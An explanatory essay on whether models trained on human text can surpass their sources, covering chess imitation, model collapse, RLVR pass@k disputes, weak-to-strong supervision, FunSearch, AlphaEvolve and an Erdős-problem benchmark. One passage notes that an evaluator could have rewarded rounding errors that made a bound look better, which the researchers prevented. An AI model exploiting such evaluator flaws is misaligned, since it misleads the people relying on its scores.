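A perfect predictor of human text would be far more capable than any person, but nobody has built one. How close training can get to a perfect predictor depends partly on whether a model can improve in small steps.

In the list of prime factors, each digit that the model can't predict at all adds log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, to its loss, so a factor with 300 digits adds about 1,000 bits. A model that could factor large numbers would avoid this loss, but a model that has learned half of a factoring method predicts the digits no better than one that has learned none of it. Training improves a model by small changes, and here no small change is likely to help. Small changes can help a model predict blood pressure, because it already helps to know that drugs of a certain type usually lower it by 5 to 15 points, and each further piece of pharmacology can improve the prediction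 a little.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and more distant parts of the world only roughly, because extra detail brings diminishing returns and training has many other things to improve.

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) reports that models appeared to be much better than people at predicting the next word. It also reports that models trained only on lists of moves in a board game had formed internal representations of the board. So predicting text can teach a model about things the text doesn't state, as Finzi and colleagues also found with hidden cells. Bowman adds that the models of 2023 reasoned with such representations only weakly and sporadically. Being better than people at predicting the next word also doesn't make a model better than them at medicine.

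A model that predicts human text well does not automatically give good answers. If it predicts people perfectly, it will make their mistakes as often as they do, as a perfect predictor of human Go moves would. The model may contain the knowledge needed to do better, but its users need a way to draw it out.

### Copying chess players and beating them

One way to get a model to outperform the people it learned from is to stop it from choosing answers in the same proportions as they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean that a model trained to imitate a group of experts outperforms every one of them.

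Their first result supports the ceiling claim. Suppose that k experts contribute equally to the data, and that in some situation expert i gives answer y with probability fᵢ(y). A model that imitates the data perfectly gives that answer with the average probability

f̄(y) = (f₁(y) + … + fₖ(y)) / k

The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, and an average can't be higher than the highest score. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, the model scores 60 on average. This is true even with unlimited data and a perfect learning method.

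A setting called temperature, written τ, can get around this problem. A language model gives each possible continuation a probability and then picks one at random. Before picking, the program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most likely continuation, which has the same effect as a vote among the experts.

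Suppose players choose the right move 40% of the time and each of two wrong moves 30% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies picks the right move 40% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1, and every time if it always takes the most common move. If players instead choose one of the wrong moves 50% of the time, taking the most common move is always wrong. The table shows how often the model picks the right move at different temperatures.

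| Temperature | Wrong moves chosen 30% and 30% of the time | Wrong moves chosen 50% and 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature therefore removes mistakes that people make in different ways, but it makes widely shared mistakes worse.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can also outperform a single expert who sometimes answers at random and otherwise gives the best answer, because the best answer is still the most common. This is an exception to Verma's rule that imitation can't surpass its source.

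To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues used a collection of about a billion games played on Lichess in 2023. They trained three networks only on games by lower-rated players, with the players' ratings capped at 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The networks received the moves and results as text, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against Stockfish at three strength levels. A network lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

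The networks capped at 1000 and 1300 exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.001, both reached a rating of around 1500. Lichess starts newcomers at 1500, so this wasn't strong play, but the network capped at 1000 was almost 500 points above the best players it had learned from. A player with that lead should score over 90% against them.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first network's chance of winning, as Stockfish estimated it, by only about two percentage points a move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

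The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues think its data weren't varied enough. In positions that came up more than 100 times, players' moves varied less in the collections with higher caps. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes.

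This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three collections of games, and the measure of variety leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. Another possibility is that a fairly small network that isn't given the board position can't get much beyond a rating of 1500, whichever games it learns from. The other two networks levelled off at about that rating, which fits either explanation.

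Zhang and colleagues also tested language models on questions about Wikipedia articles, and lower temperatures improved the answers. However, the test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training data.

### Specialists and combinations

Voting works badly on subjects that most people get wrong. Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can outperform all its sources. It can choose among specialists, or it can combine what they know.

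They tested all three ways on invented facts, so that the model couldn't already know the answers. To make these facts, they replaced the names in a network of real facts with fictional ones. They then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about others. They trained a language model on paragraphs by these experts and asked it to complete statements of fact.

Voting removes errors only if the experts' mistakes are largely independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. For any given fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, and the other 80 were usually divided among many different wrong answers.

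Choosing among specialists works if experts write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, and that each writes 80% of the text about their own field. On legal questions, a model that samples in proportion to the text will be right

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

of the time, and the same goes for cryptography. Each expert is right only 60% of the time across both fields, so the model beats both of them even at a temperature of 1. The theorem about averages doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every expert contributes equally on every question. If the lawyer and the cryptographer did that, the model would also be right 60% of the time.

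In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better the more the experts kept to subjects they knew. Real people write a lot about subjects they don't understand, so this accuracy is harder to reach by training on the internet.

Combining different experts' knowledge is harder still. If one expert knows who employs a person and another knows which city that employer is based in, neither alone can work out where the person's employer is based. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly. It was also trained on 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert could work out, which taught it the form of the task.

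On questions that needed two experts' knowledge, the model was right 34% of the time. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, were right 20% of the time. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, so the data need to contain many examples of people combining facts. Varying the wording of the single facts raised accuracy to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that when the model writes out the step, it can answer by choosing the right expert for each part, since some expert knows the answer to each.

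So a model can do better than any of its sources in this way, but not very reliably. The model tested had nearly all the facts it needed, but when it wrote nothing down, it failed to connect them about two times in three.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

People often teach a pretrained model by labelling examples or judging its answers, but the model may already be better at the task than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this problem in a 2023 paper on what they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They used a less capable model to teach a more capable one, as a stand-in for a person teaching a superhuman machine. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper as one of several signs that models can improve on the sources of their training data.

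A weak teacher can be enough because it doesn't have to supply the ability. A model trained on millions of film reviews may already represent the difference between favourable and unfavourable ones, and the labels mainly identify that difference as the one to report. Suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of the reviews at random. The simplest rule that fits most of the labels is then the correct one, and a student that learns it will agree with the teacher 80% of the time and be right nearly all the time.

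If the teacher instead misreads every sarcastic review, a capable student may learn to misread sarcasm too. Greater ability can make this worse, because a more capable student is better at spotting the pattern in the teacher's mistakes. As with voting, the result depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic.

Bowman reports that humans can teach language models to do some simple tasks more accurately than the humans themselves. This shows that a model's ability isn't limited to that of its most recent teacher. It is weaker evidence against the ceiling claim as a whole, because the model may have acquired the ability from other people's writing.

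### What imitation leaves out

Imitation can make a model more reliable than its sources, give it a wider range of knowledge than any one of them, and sometimes let it connect facts that none of them had connected. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a model that learns a general rule from an expert's choices can also apply it to problems far larger than the expert could practically handle. For example, a dispatcher who plans good routes for 20 vans might train a model to plan routes for 2,000.

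A model can also outperform its examples. Zhang and colleagues describe Decision Transformer, a system that learns from records of past attempts and their scores. When users ask for a high score, it can do better than the best attempt in its training data. This presumably works only if the connection between choices and scores holds beyond the examples.

None of this shows that a model can discover something fundamentally new by imitation. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories don't cover the discovery of skills. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. A predictor might find an unnoticed law behind recorded observations, as in the example of Brahe's journal, but the experiments with chess players and invented facts don't test this.

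However, combining facts can sometimes amount to discovery. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Apparently nobody had put the two together, and Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment. A model good at combining facts could make suggestions like this from human text alone.

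But Swanson's idea remained a guess until a small trial in 1989 found that fish oil helped some patients. Other combinations that look just as promising turn out to be wrong. If the existing text doesn't show which are right, a model that only imitates people can't find out. It also can't detect a mistake that all its sources share, unless something else in them reveals it.

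## Models trained on their own output, 2023–2026

A model trained only to imitate people has no way to check its own answers, but it can generate as much text as needed. Since 2023, researchers have studied what happens when models are trained on that text. A model that merely copies its own output degrades, but most proposals for self-improvement add something else to the training loop, so the common view that such systems must degrade doesn't necessarily apply to them.

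### Copies of copies

The simplest case is a bell curve fitted repeatedly to its own samples. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people and fits a bell curve to them by calculating the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). They then throw the measurements away, draw 100 heights at random from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat.

A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true mean, so the variance calculated from 100 values is on average 1% too small. After t generations, the expected variance is 0.99ᵗ times the first curve's, which is 37% after 100 generations. A typical attempt has only about 13% left by then. The average is higher because the variance happens to grow in a few attempts.

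Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the 1% error. The expected variance then stays constant, but the curve still collapses. The same thing happens to a quantity that is equally likely to rise or fall by half at each step. Its expected value never changes, but one rise and one fall leave only 75% of it, so over many steps it almost certainly shrinks towards zero. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 even with the correction, whatever the shape of the original data. The mean also drifts, because nothing in the later samples returns it to its original value.

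*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) simulates this process for bell curves and biased coins, with 100 samples per generation. With a coin, the chance that two tosses differ falls on average by exactly 1% per generation. Once all 100 tosses in a generation come up heads, the next model gives tails a probability of zero, so no later generation can contain tails.

Shumailov and colleagues call the general effect model collapse. In its early stage, rare things disappear. A phrase that makes up one in a thousand phrases has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand, and if it is absent, a model that only reproduces the sample's frequencies can't pass it on. Later, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. The effect can be worse if the model can't represent the data exactly or if training doesn't find the best fit.

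To test this on language, the researchers further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word), from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The researchers then gave the model the Wikipedia articles in stretches of 64 tokens, had it write the next 64 after each, and trained the next generation on its output.

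When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles at each generation, performance got only slightly worse.

The experiment generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which removes unusual wording at every step and may have caused part of the damage. Other researchers later found that models degrade faster when they generate text at a low temperature. The same setting helped chess networks beat the players they had learned from because it removes rare mistakes, but it also removes rare correct output.

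### Keeping the original data

In the bell-curve example, someone throws away measurements that are still good. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if each generation's output is added to the existing data instead of replacing it.

Researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on very simple children's stories. When each new model trained only on stories written by the previous one, its predictions got worse. When the researchers instead added each model's stories to the existing ones, predictions stayed as good or improved slightly. The extra data doesn't fully explain this difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with a growing number of new ones.

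They explain the difference with a simple statistical model, a straight-line fit. The same reasoning applies to estimating an average, where the squared error from one batch of data can be counted as 1 unit. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds another unit. If the batches accumulate, the new batch in round i is 1/i of the data, so its random error moves the estimate only 1/i as far and adds 1/i² to the squared error.

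| Training data in round i | Squared error added | Total after 100 rounds | Total after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new batch, old data discarded | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| i new batches, old data discarded | 1/i | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| One new batch, old data kept | 1/i² | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The last total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however long the process runs.

The results for other kinds of data were less consistent. When data accumulated, models that generate the shapes of molecules stayed about as good, but models that generate faces slowly got worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. They still did much better than face models whose data was replaced, which ended up producing nearly the same face every time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a different type of image model got worse quickly even though data accumulated, and they don't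 know why.

Keeping the original data can therefore prevent collapse, at least in many cases, but it doesn't make a model improve on those data. In the example of the average, the error is never smaller than it was after the first round.

The original data don't have to come from people, either. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, wrote the children's stories used in the experiment. The later models were protected by a fixed body of text that their own errors couldn't change.

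Losing variety isn't always harmful. Languages tend to become more regular as each generation learns from the last, and *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that generations of simple neural networks trained on generated data can similarly settle on a structured set of data instead of decaying. These networks are much simpler than language models, but the result shows that repeated training on generated data doesn't have to make the output meaningless.

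### Choosing which output to keep

People who train models on generated text rarely use all of it. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 87% of the accepted answers are right. If the next model is trained on these answers and is also right 87% of the time, filtering its answers with the same verifier raises the share of right answers to 97%.

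The verifier never writes an answer and makes a fair number of mistakes, but it only has to be more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. In a 2024 paper, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues tested this on a standard matrix calculation and on news summaries. Training on unfiltered output caused collapse in both cases, and they found that even an imperfect verifier could prevent it.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose 10% of the answers contain the same error, which the verifier always accepts, while it accepts only 90% of the right answers. Each round then raises the ratio of this error to right answers by about 11%. Within 18 rounds the error is more common than the right answer, although the verifier accepts nearly everything the model writes.

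Some filters don't check whether the output is correct. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) selects training images by how much variety they preserve, which reduces collapse in image generators. Such a filter can slow the loss of what the original data contained, but it can't distinguish good new ideas from bad ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also stresses keeping enough real data, because it describes recovery as nearly impossible once a model has collapsed.

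### Zenil's case against self-improvement

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, Hector Zenil uses model collapse to argue against the "singularity", the idea that machines will improve themselves into something far beyond human intelligence. He imagines a model that trains in each round on a mixture

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q

where P is the true distribution of the data, Q is the model's own output, and α is the share of the training signal that comes from outside. If α stays at 10%, an ideal learner gets closer to the truth each time, and after 20 rounds only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the original gap is left. If α is zero, the model gradually loses variety, as the bell curve does, and drifts away from the truth with nothing to pull it back. He adds that by the data processing inequality the model can't gain information about P from its own output.

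Zenil then argues that the singularity requires machines that need less and less outside input, human or otherwise. He takes this to mean that α approaches zero, and therefore that collapse follows.

The mathematics assumes a loop in which the model's only aim is to match the distribution of its training data. Zenil counts simulations, feedback from the environment and the decisions of an independent verifier as outside signals, and he accepts that his theorems don't cover programs such as AlphaZero. So the argument mostly depends on the claim that a self-improving machine would have to give up such signals. That claim seems wrong, because a machine that designs its own experiments and reads its own instruments may need no people, but α stays well above zero since the results don't depend on what the machine believes.

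Models don't always collapse when the share of outside data shrinks, either. In the experiments where stories accumulated, the original stories made up half of the second training set, a third of the next, and so on towards zero. Yet the error in the corresponding statistical model stays bounded.

Zenil also doubts that verifiers can help outside formal subjects such as games and programming, because no perfect verifier exists for language or the physical world. But the example with 60% right answers shows that a verifier doesn't need to be perfect. His better point is that verifiers trained on the model's output can learn its errors and accept them.

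His proposed remedy is a symbolic method that looks for short programs that could have produced the data. Given 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, it would consider "keep doubling" along with every other short program that fits, and give each program 1,024 times as much weight as one 10 bits longer. This may well be a good way to find laws. But predicting data better doesn't guarantee finding the rule that produced it. In an experiment from a later version of the paper, a statistical method predicted the next bit in a sequence much better than a transformer did, but was no better at finding the underlying rule or extending it to new cases.

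However, the data processing inequality covers searching for programs as well as training networks. If it showed that a network can't improve without outside data, it would also show that the symbolic method can't. Both methods can become more capable by computing, but neither can learn new facts about the world that way. The earlier version said that language models can't produce truly novel concepts or laws, whereas the later one explicitly doesn't claim that a neural network can't produce a novel proposition.

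### What a model can solve in 256 attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids Zenil's closed loop because a program checks the model's final answer to each problem against the correct one. By 2025 RLVR had made language models much better at mathematics and programming, and many people expected it to give the models new abilities, as self-play had done for AlphaGo Zero.

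The main measure in the dispute about this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. This table uses invented figures for a test with 60 easier problems and 40 harder ones.

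| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt, easier problems | 30% | 90% |
| Chance per attempt, harder problems | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 18% | 54% |
| Average pass@256 | 97% | 60% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models by comparing them before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Verma saw the same pattern on a smaller scale, as first-attempt accuracy rose and success over 64 attempts fell.

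Yue and colleagues found that a base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version could solve on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. They also found that the base model was about as likely to produce the trained model's solutions as its own most likely ones, although they checked this on only two problems.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025) concludes that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and is limited by it. Six versions of the training algorithm gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend what the base model could solve. The paper limits its conclusion to current methods and suggests that better exploration, longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might do more.

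RLVR might have trouble with the hardest problems because the model usually makes only about eight attempts at each problem during training. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time, leaving no successful attempt to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

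### Lucky answers and longer training

One objection to Yue's result is that a right answer can come from wrong reasoning. Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, but 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer at least once. A large number of attempts (k) might therefore overstate the ability of base models, whose guesses vary more.

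Wen and colleagues made this objection in a 2025 paper and proposed counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model they studied stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at large k.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions themselves. They checked 25 elementary maths problems that the base model rarely got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On the AIME, they found one for 5 out of 6 problems. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that luck explains most of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues also found the same pattern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, so guessing almost never works. The objection probably weakens the AIME result at k = 1,024, but it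 matters less elsewhere.

Another reply is that most experiments stopped too early. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia used a method they called ProRL to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model often succeeded where the base model failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, but on some maths tests the trained model was no more likely to solve a problem when given many attempts. The base model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so the experiment doesn't show what RLVR can do with a model that has only been pretrained.

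*The Invisible Leash*, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, argues the opposite. If a model gives a solution a probability of exactly zero, it never produces that solution, so training can't reinforce it. The researchers counted the correct answers that models gained and lost in training and generally found more losses than gains, including for the ProRL model.

The theoretical part of this argument rules out less than it seems to. A language model normally gives every continuation a probability above zero. Training on one problem also changes the parameters that the model uses for all the others, so a solution can become much more likely without ever appearing in training. The counts are the stronger evidence because they describe what happened in practice.

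### Results from 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers the best new evidence on why pass@256 can fall even if a model is learning to solve new problems. One success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 1/8, and at that rate a model is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but it keeps pushing the model towards a few favoured approaches. Presumably this sometimes removes an unusual approach that another problem needs.

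Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of about 7,500 maths problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the average share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more of the other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. This version of the method gave the model no successful examples from those problems. The model improved because training made its failed attempts less likely, which made other attempts more likely.

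These results suggest that a model can learn something new even when its pass@256 falls. They are weaker evidence that RLVR adds much. If the base model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so some of the "unsolvable" problems may only have been very hard. The method that Chen and colleagues finally recommend gives most of the weight to unsolved problems. It raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, but that is three more problems out of 30. On the other three tests it roughly matched the base model. Chen and colleagues used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, and don't know whether larger models behave the same way.

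Other work from 2026 supports different sides:

- *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) protects problems that the base model solves only occasionally. It says this preserves existing abilities, and that adding new ones takes something more, such as distillation, search or tools.
- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looks inside the networks and finds that training changes their final outputs but not how they represent errors in arithmetic.
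- *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on solvable problems can make previously unsolvable ones solvable.

The last of these gives the clearest account of how a new ability might arise. A solution with many steps fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the success rates of all the steps multiplied together. Suppose a model gets each step right 60% of the time, independently. It completes a 30-step solution about once in 4.5 million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on short problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes the 30 steps 4% of the time, and at least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

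In this example, training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but it can now solve a problem that nobody could in practice have got it to solve before. One side could correctly say that the model learned no new steps, and the other that it can now solve a new problem.

### Whether reliability is a new ability

Producing a solution at least once does not show that a base model already had the ability to solve the problem, since the random motion of Ashby's air molecules would also eventually produce answers to trigonometry problems. Yue and colleagues recognise that random output would eventually contain any solution, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

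AlphaGo Zero is a good test of the idea. Before training, its network was random, so it gave some probability to every legal move and therefore to every game it would later play. Nobody concludes from this that it could already beat professionals. By chance, it would pick the right move from 250 options at each of 100 turns in about one in 10²⁴⁰ games.

Whether training has produced a new ability depends on how many attempts the model needed to succeed before it. If training raises the chance of success from 30% to 90%, it is reasonable to say that it made an existing ability reliable. "New ability" is the more natural description if the chance rises from one in a billion to 90%. The cases in between differ by degree, but counting the problems solved within 256 attempts (k = 256) imposes a sharp cutoff.

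Reliability also matters more when nobody can check the answers. A user with a verifier can run the base model 256 times and keep a solution that passes. But if only 1% of the answers are right and there is no verifier, the user has no good way to choose among them, so the base model can't solve the problem in any useful sense, while a model that is right 90% of the time can.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right about current training, the ceiling claim doesn't follow. They compare trained models with base models, not with people. A base model that finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts may be finding something no person has found. Training the model to find that solution reliably would then take it past the human level, even though the base model could already find it occasionally.

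### What a verifier adds

Each check of an answer, like the result of a game, gives the model at most 1 bit of information, usually about whether one of its own attempts is right. The model couldn't get this information by copying all its attempts. A verifier can provide it even if the verifier could never have written a solution.

In the experiments by Yue, Chen and their colleagues, people had supplied the maths problems and the correct answers. A defender of the ceiling claim could say that the verifier was just passing on human knowledge. Absolute Zero, a system that Andrew Zhao and colleagues described in 2025, removes most of that supply. One language model sets itself short programming tasks and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the programs to check the results. It has three kinds of task:

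- given a program and an input, predict the output;
- given a program and an output, find an input that produces it;
- given some inputs and outputs, write a program that connects them.

The model earns a reward for solving tasks and another for setting them. If it solves a task in a quarter of its attempts, setting that task earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Setting a task that it always or never solves earns nothing. This steers the model towards tasks that are hard but possible, and as it improves it has to find harder ones.

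Zhao and colleagues reported that the system scored slightly higher on average across programming and mathematics tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. It still began with a model pretrained on human text, so it didn't learn to program from nothing. The pass@k dispute also applies to it, because better average scores don't show that it could solve problems its base model couldn't.

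In Absolute Zero, the model chooses the tasks, but running each program determines its output, and the model's predictions of that output can be wrong any number of times. So the training isn't the kind of closed loop that leads to collapse. As with AlphaGo Zero, the results all follow from fixed rules, so the system learns the consequences of a programming language and nothing about chemistry or history.

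## Results beyond what experts had achieved, 2023–2026

The tests in Absolute Zero had known answers, so even a perfect score couldn't show that a machine had found something people didn't know. Open problems are a better test, because an answer nobody had can't have been in the training data. Most clear cases come from mathematics, where a computer can often check the result.

### FunSearch

In 2023 Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch is a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with a program that scores its suggestions. Its best-known result is about cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with no three in a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. Each point in the grid has n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. On the 3-by-3 grid, the largest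 cap set has four points. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set found before FunSearch had 496.

FunSearch doesn't ask the model for the points themselves. People write a program that goes through the grid in order of priority and adds each point unless it would complete a line. They leave the function that sets the priorities to the model, and the search then repeats four steps:

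1. The model receives some of the better functions found so far and writes a new one.
2. A computer runs the program with the new function and counts the points in the resulting set.
3. FunSearch discards functions that don't work and stores the others with their scores.
4. It chooses functions for the next round, favouring high scores but keeping several separate groups, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else.

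This produced a cap set of 512 points. It is easy to check, because any two points are in line with exactly one other point. A program only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that this other point is not in the set.

FunSearch works much like Ashby's method of random settings and a veto, but with a better source of variation. There are roughly 2²⁵⁹⁰ ways to choose 512 points from 6,561, so choosing at random would be hopeless. The language model had learned from human code what a sensible function looks like, and the scores showed which functions were good for this problem. Google DeepMind (2023) acknowledges that language models often produce false statements, but that does little harm here because a bad function gets a low score.

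People supplied the problem, the fixed part of the program and the scoring rule, but none of them had a set of 512 points.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 system, applies a similar loop to longer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator, and only correct programs with high scores go back into the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the model producing the mutations.

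AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method for 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes 7. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the algebra.

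*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this a historical breakthrough, but 48 wasn't a new number. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd had published a trick based on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The left side has two products that combine x's and y's, and the right side has only one. The other two products on the right each depend on a single row or column, so they can be reused. Each of the 16 entries in the answer then needs 2 new multiplications, which makes 32, and the reusable products add 16, for a total of 48.

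Winograd's trick works only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. It does matter for matrices, so the trick can't be used on a larger matrix divided into blocks. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks, which makes it useful for larger matrices. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices this way takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, although the extra additions may cancel the saving.

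AlphaEvolve improved on a 56-year-old record for matrix multiplication methods that work on blocks. People soon improved on its result. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

Mathematicians already had methods that beat both for extremely large matrices, but these are useless in practice. The number of steps such a method needs grows as a power of the matrix size, and the lowest possible power is called ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for upper bounds on ω. Rounding errors can make a bound look better than it is, and an evaluator that didn't correct for them would have rewarded them, so the researchers converted the solution to fractions and recalculated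 everything exactly.

### Epoch's Erdős problems

DeepMind chose which FunSearch and AlphaEvolve results to publish, so the published results don't show how often such a search succeeds. Testing on a fixed set of open problems gives a better idea of the success rate.

Thomas Bloom's catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős contains 1,217, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Some are open only because few people have tried them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 that Bloom picked and considered important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

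Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It used $218 of computing to disprove one conjecture with a counterexample and $247 to prove another. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

This is unusually clear evidence that a machine can find something that was not in its training data. Nobody had a solution to any of the problems in August 2026, and the models couldn't use the internet. But they had mathematical software and 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). People also supplied the questions and checked that the Lean statements matched them.

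In further tests, Astra solved the first problem in all six attempts and the second in all four, so luck doesn't explain the two solutions. With larger budgets and different set-ups, it solved three more of the 68 problems, each in only some of its attempts. All this cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

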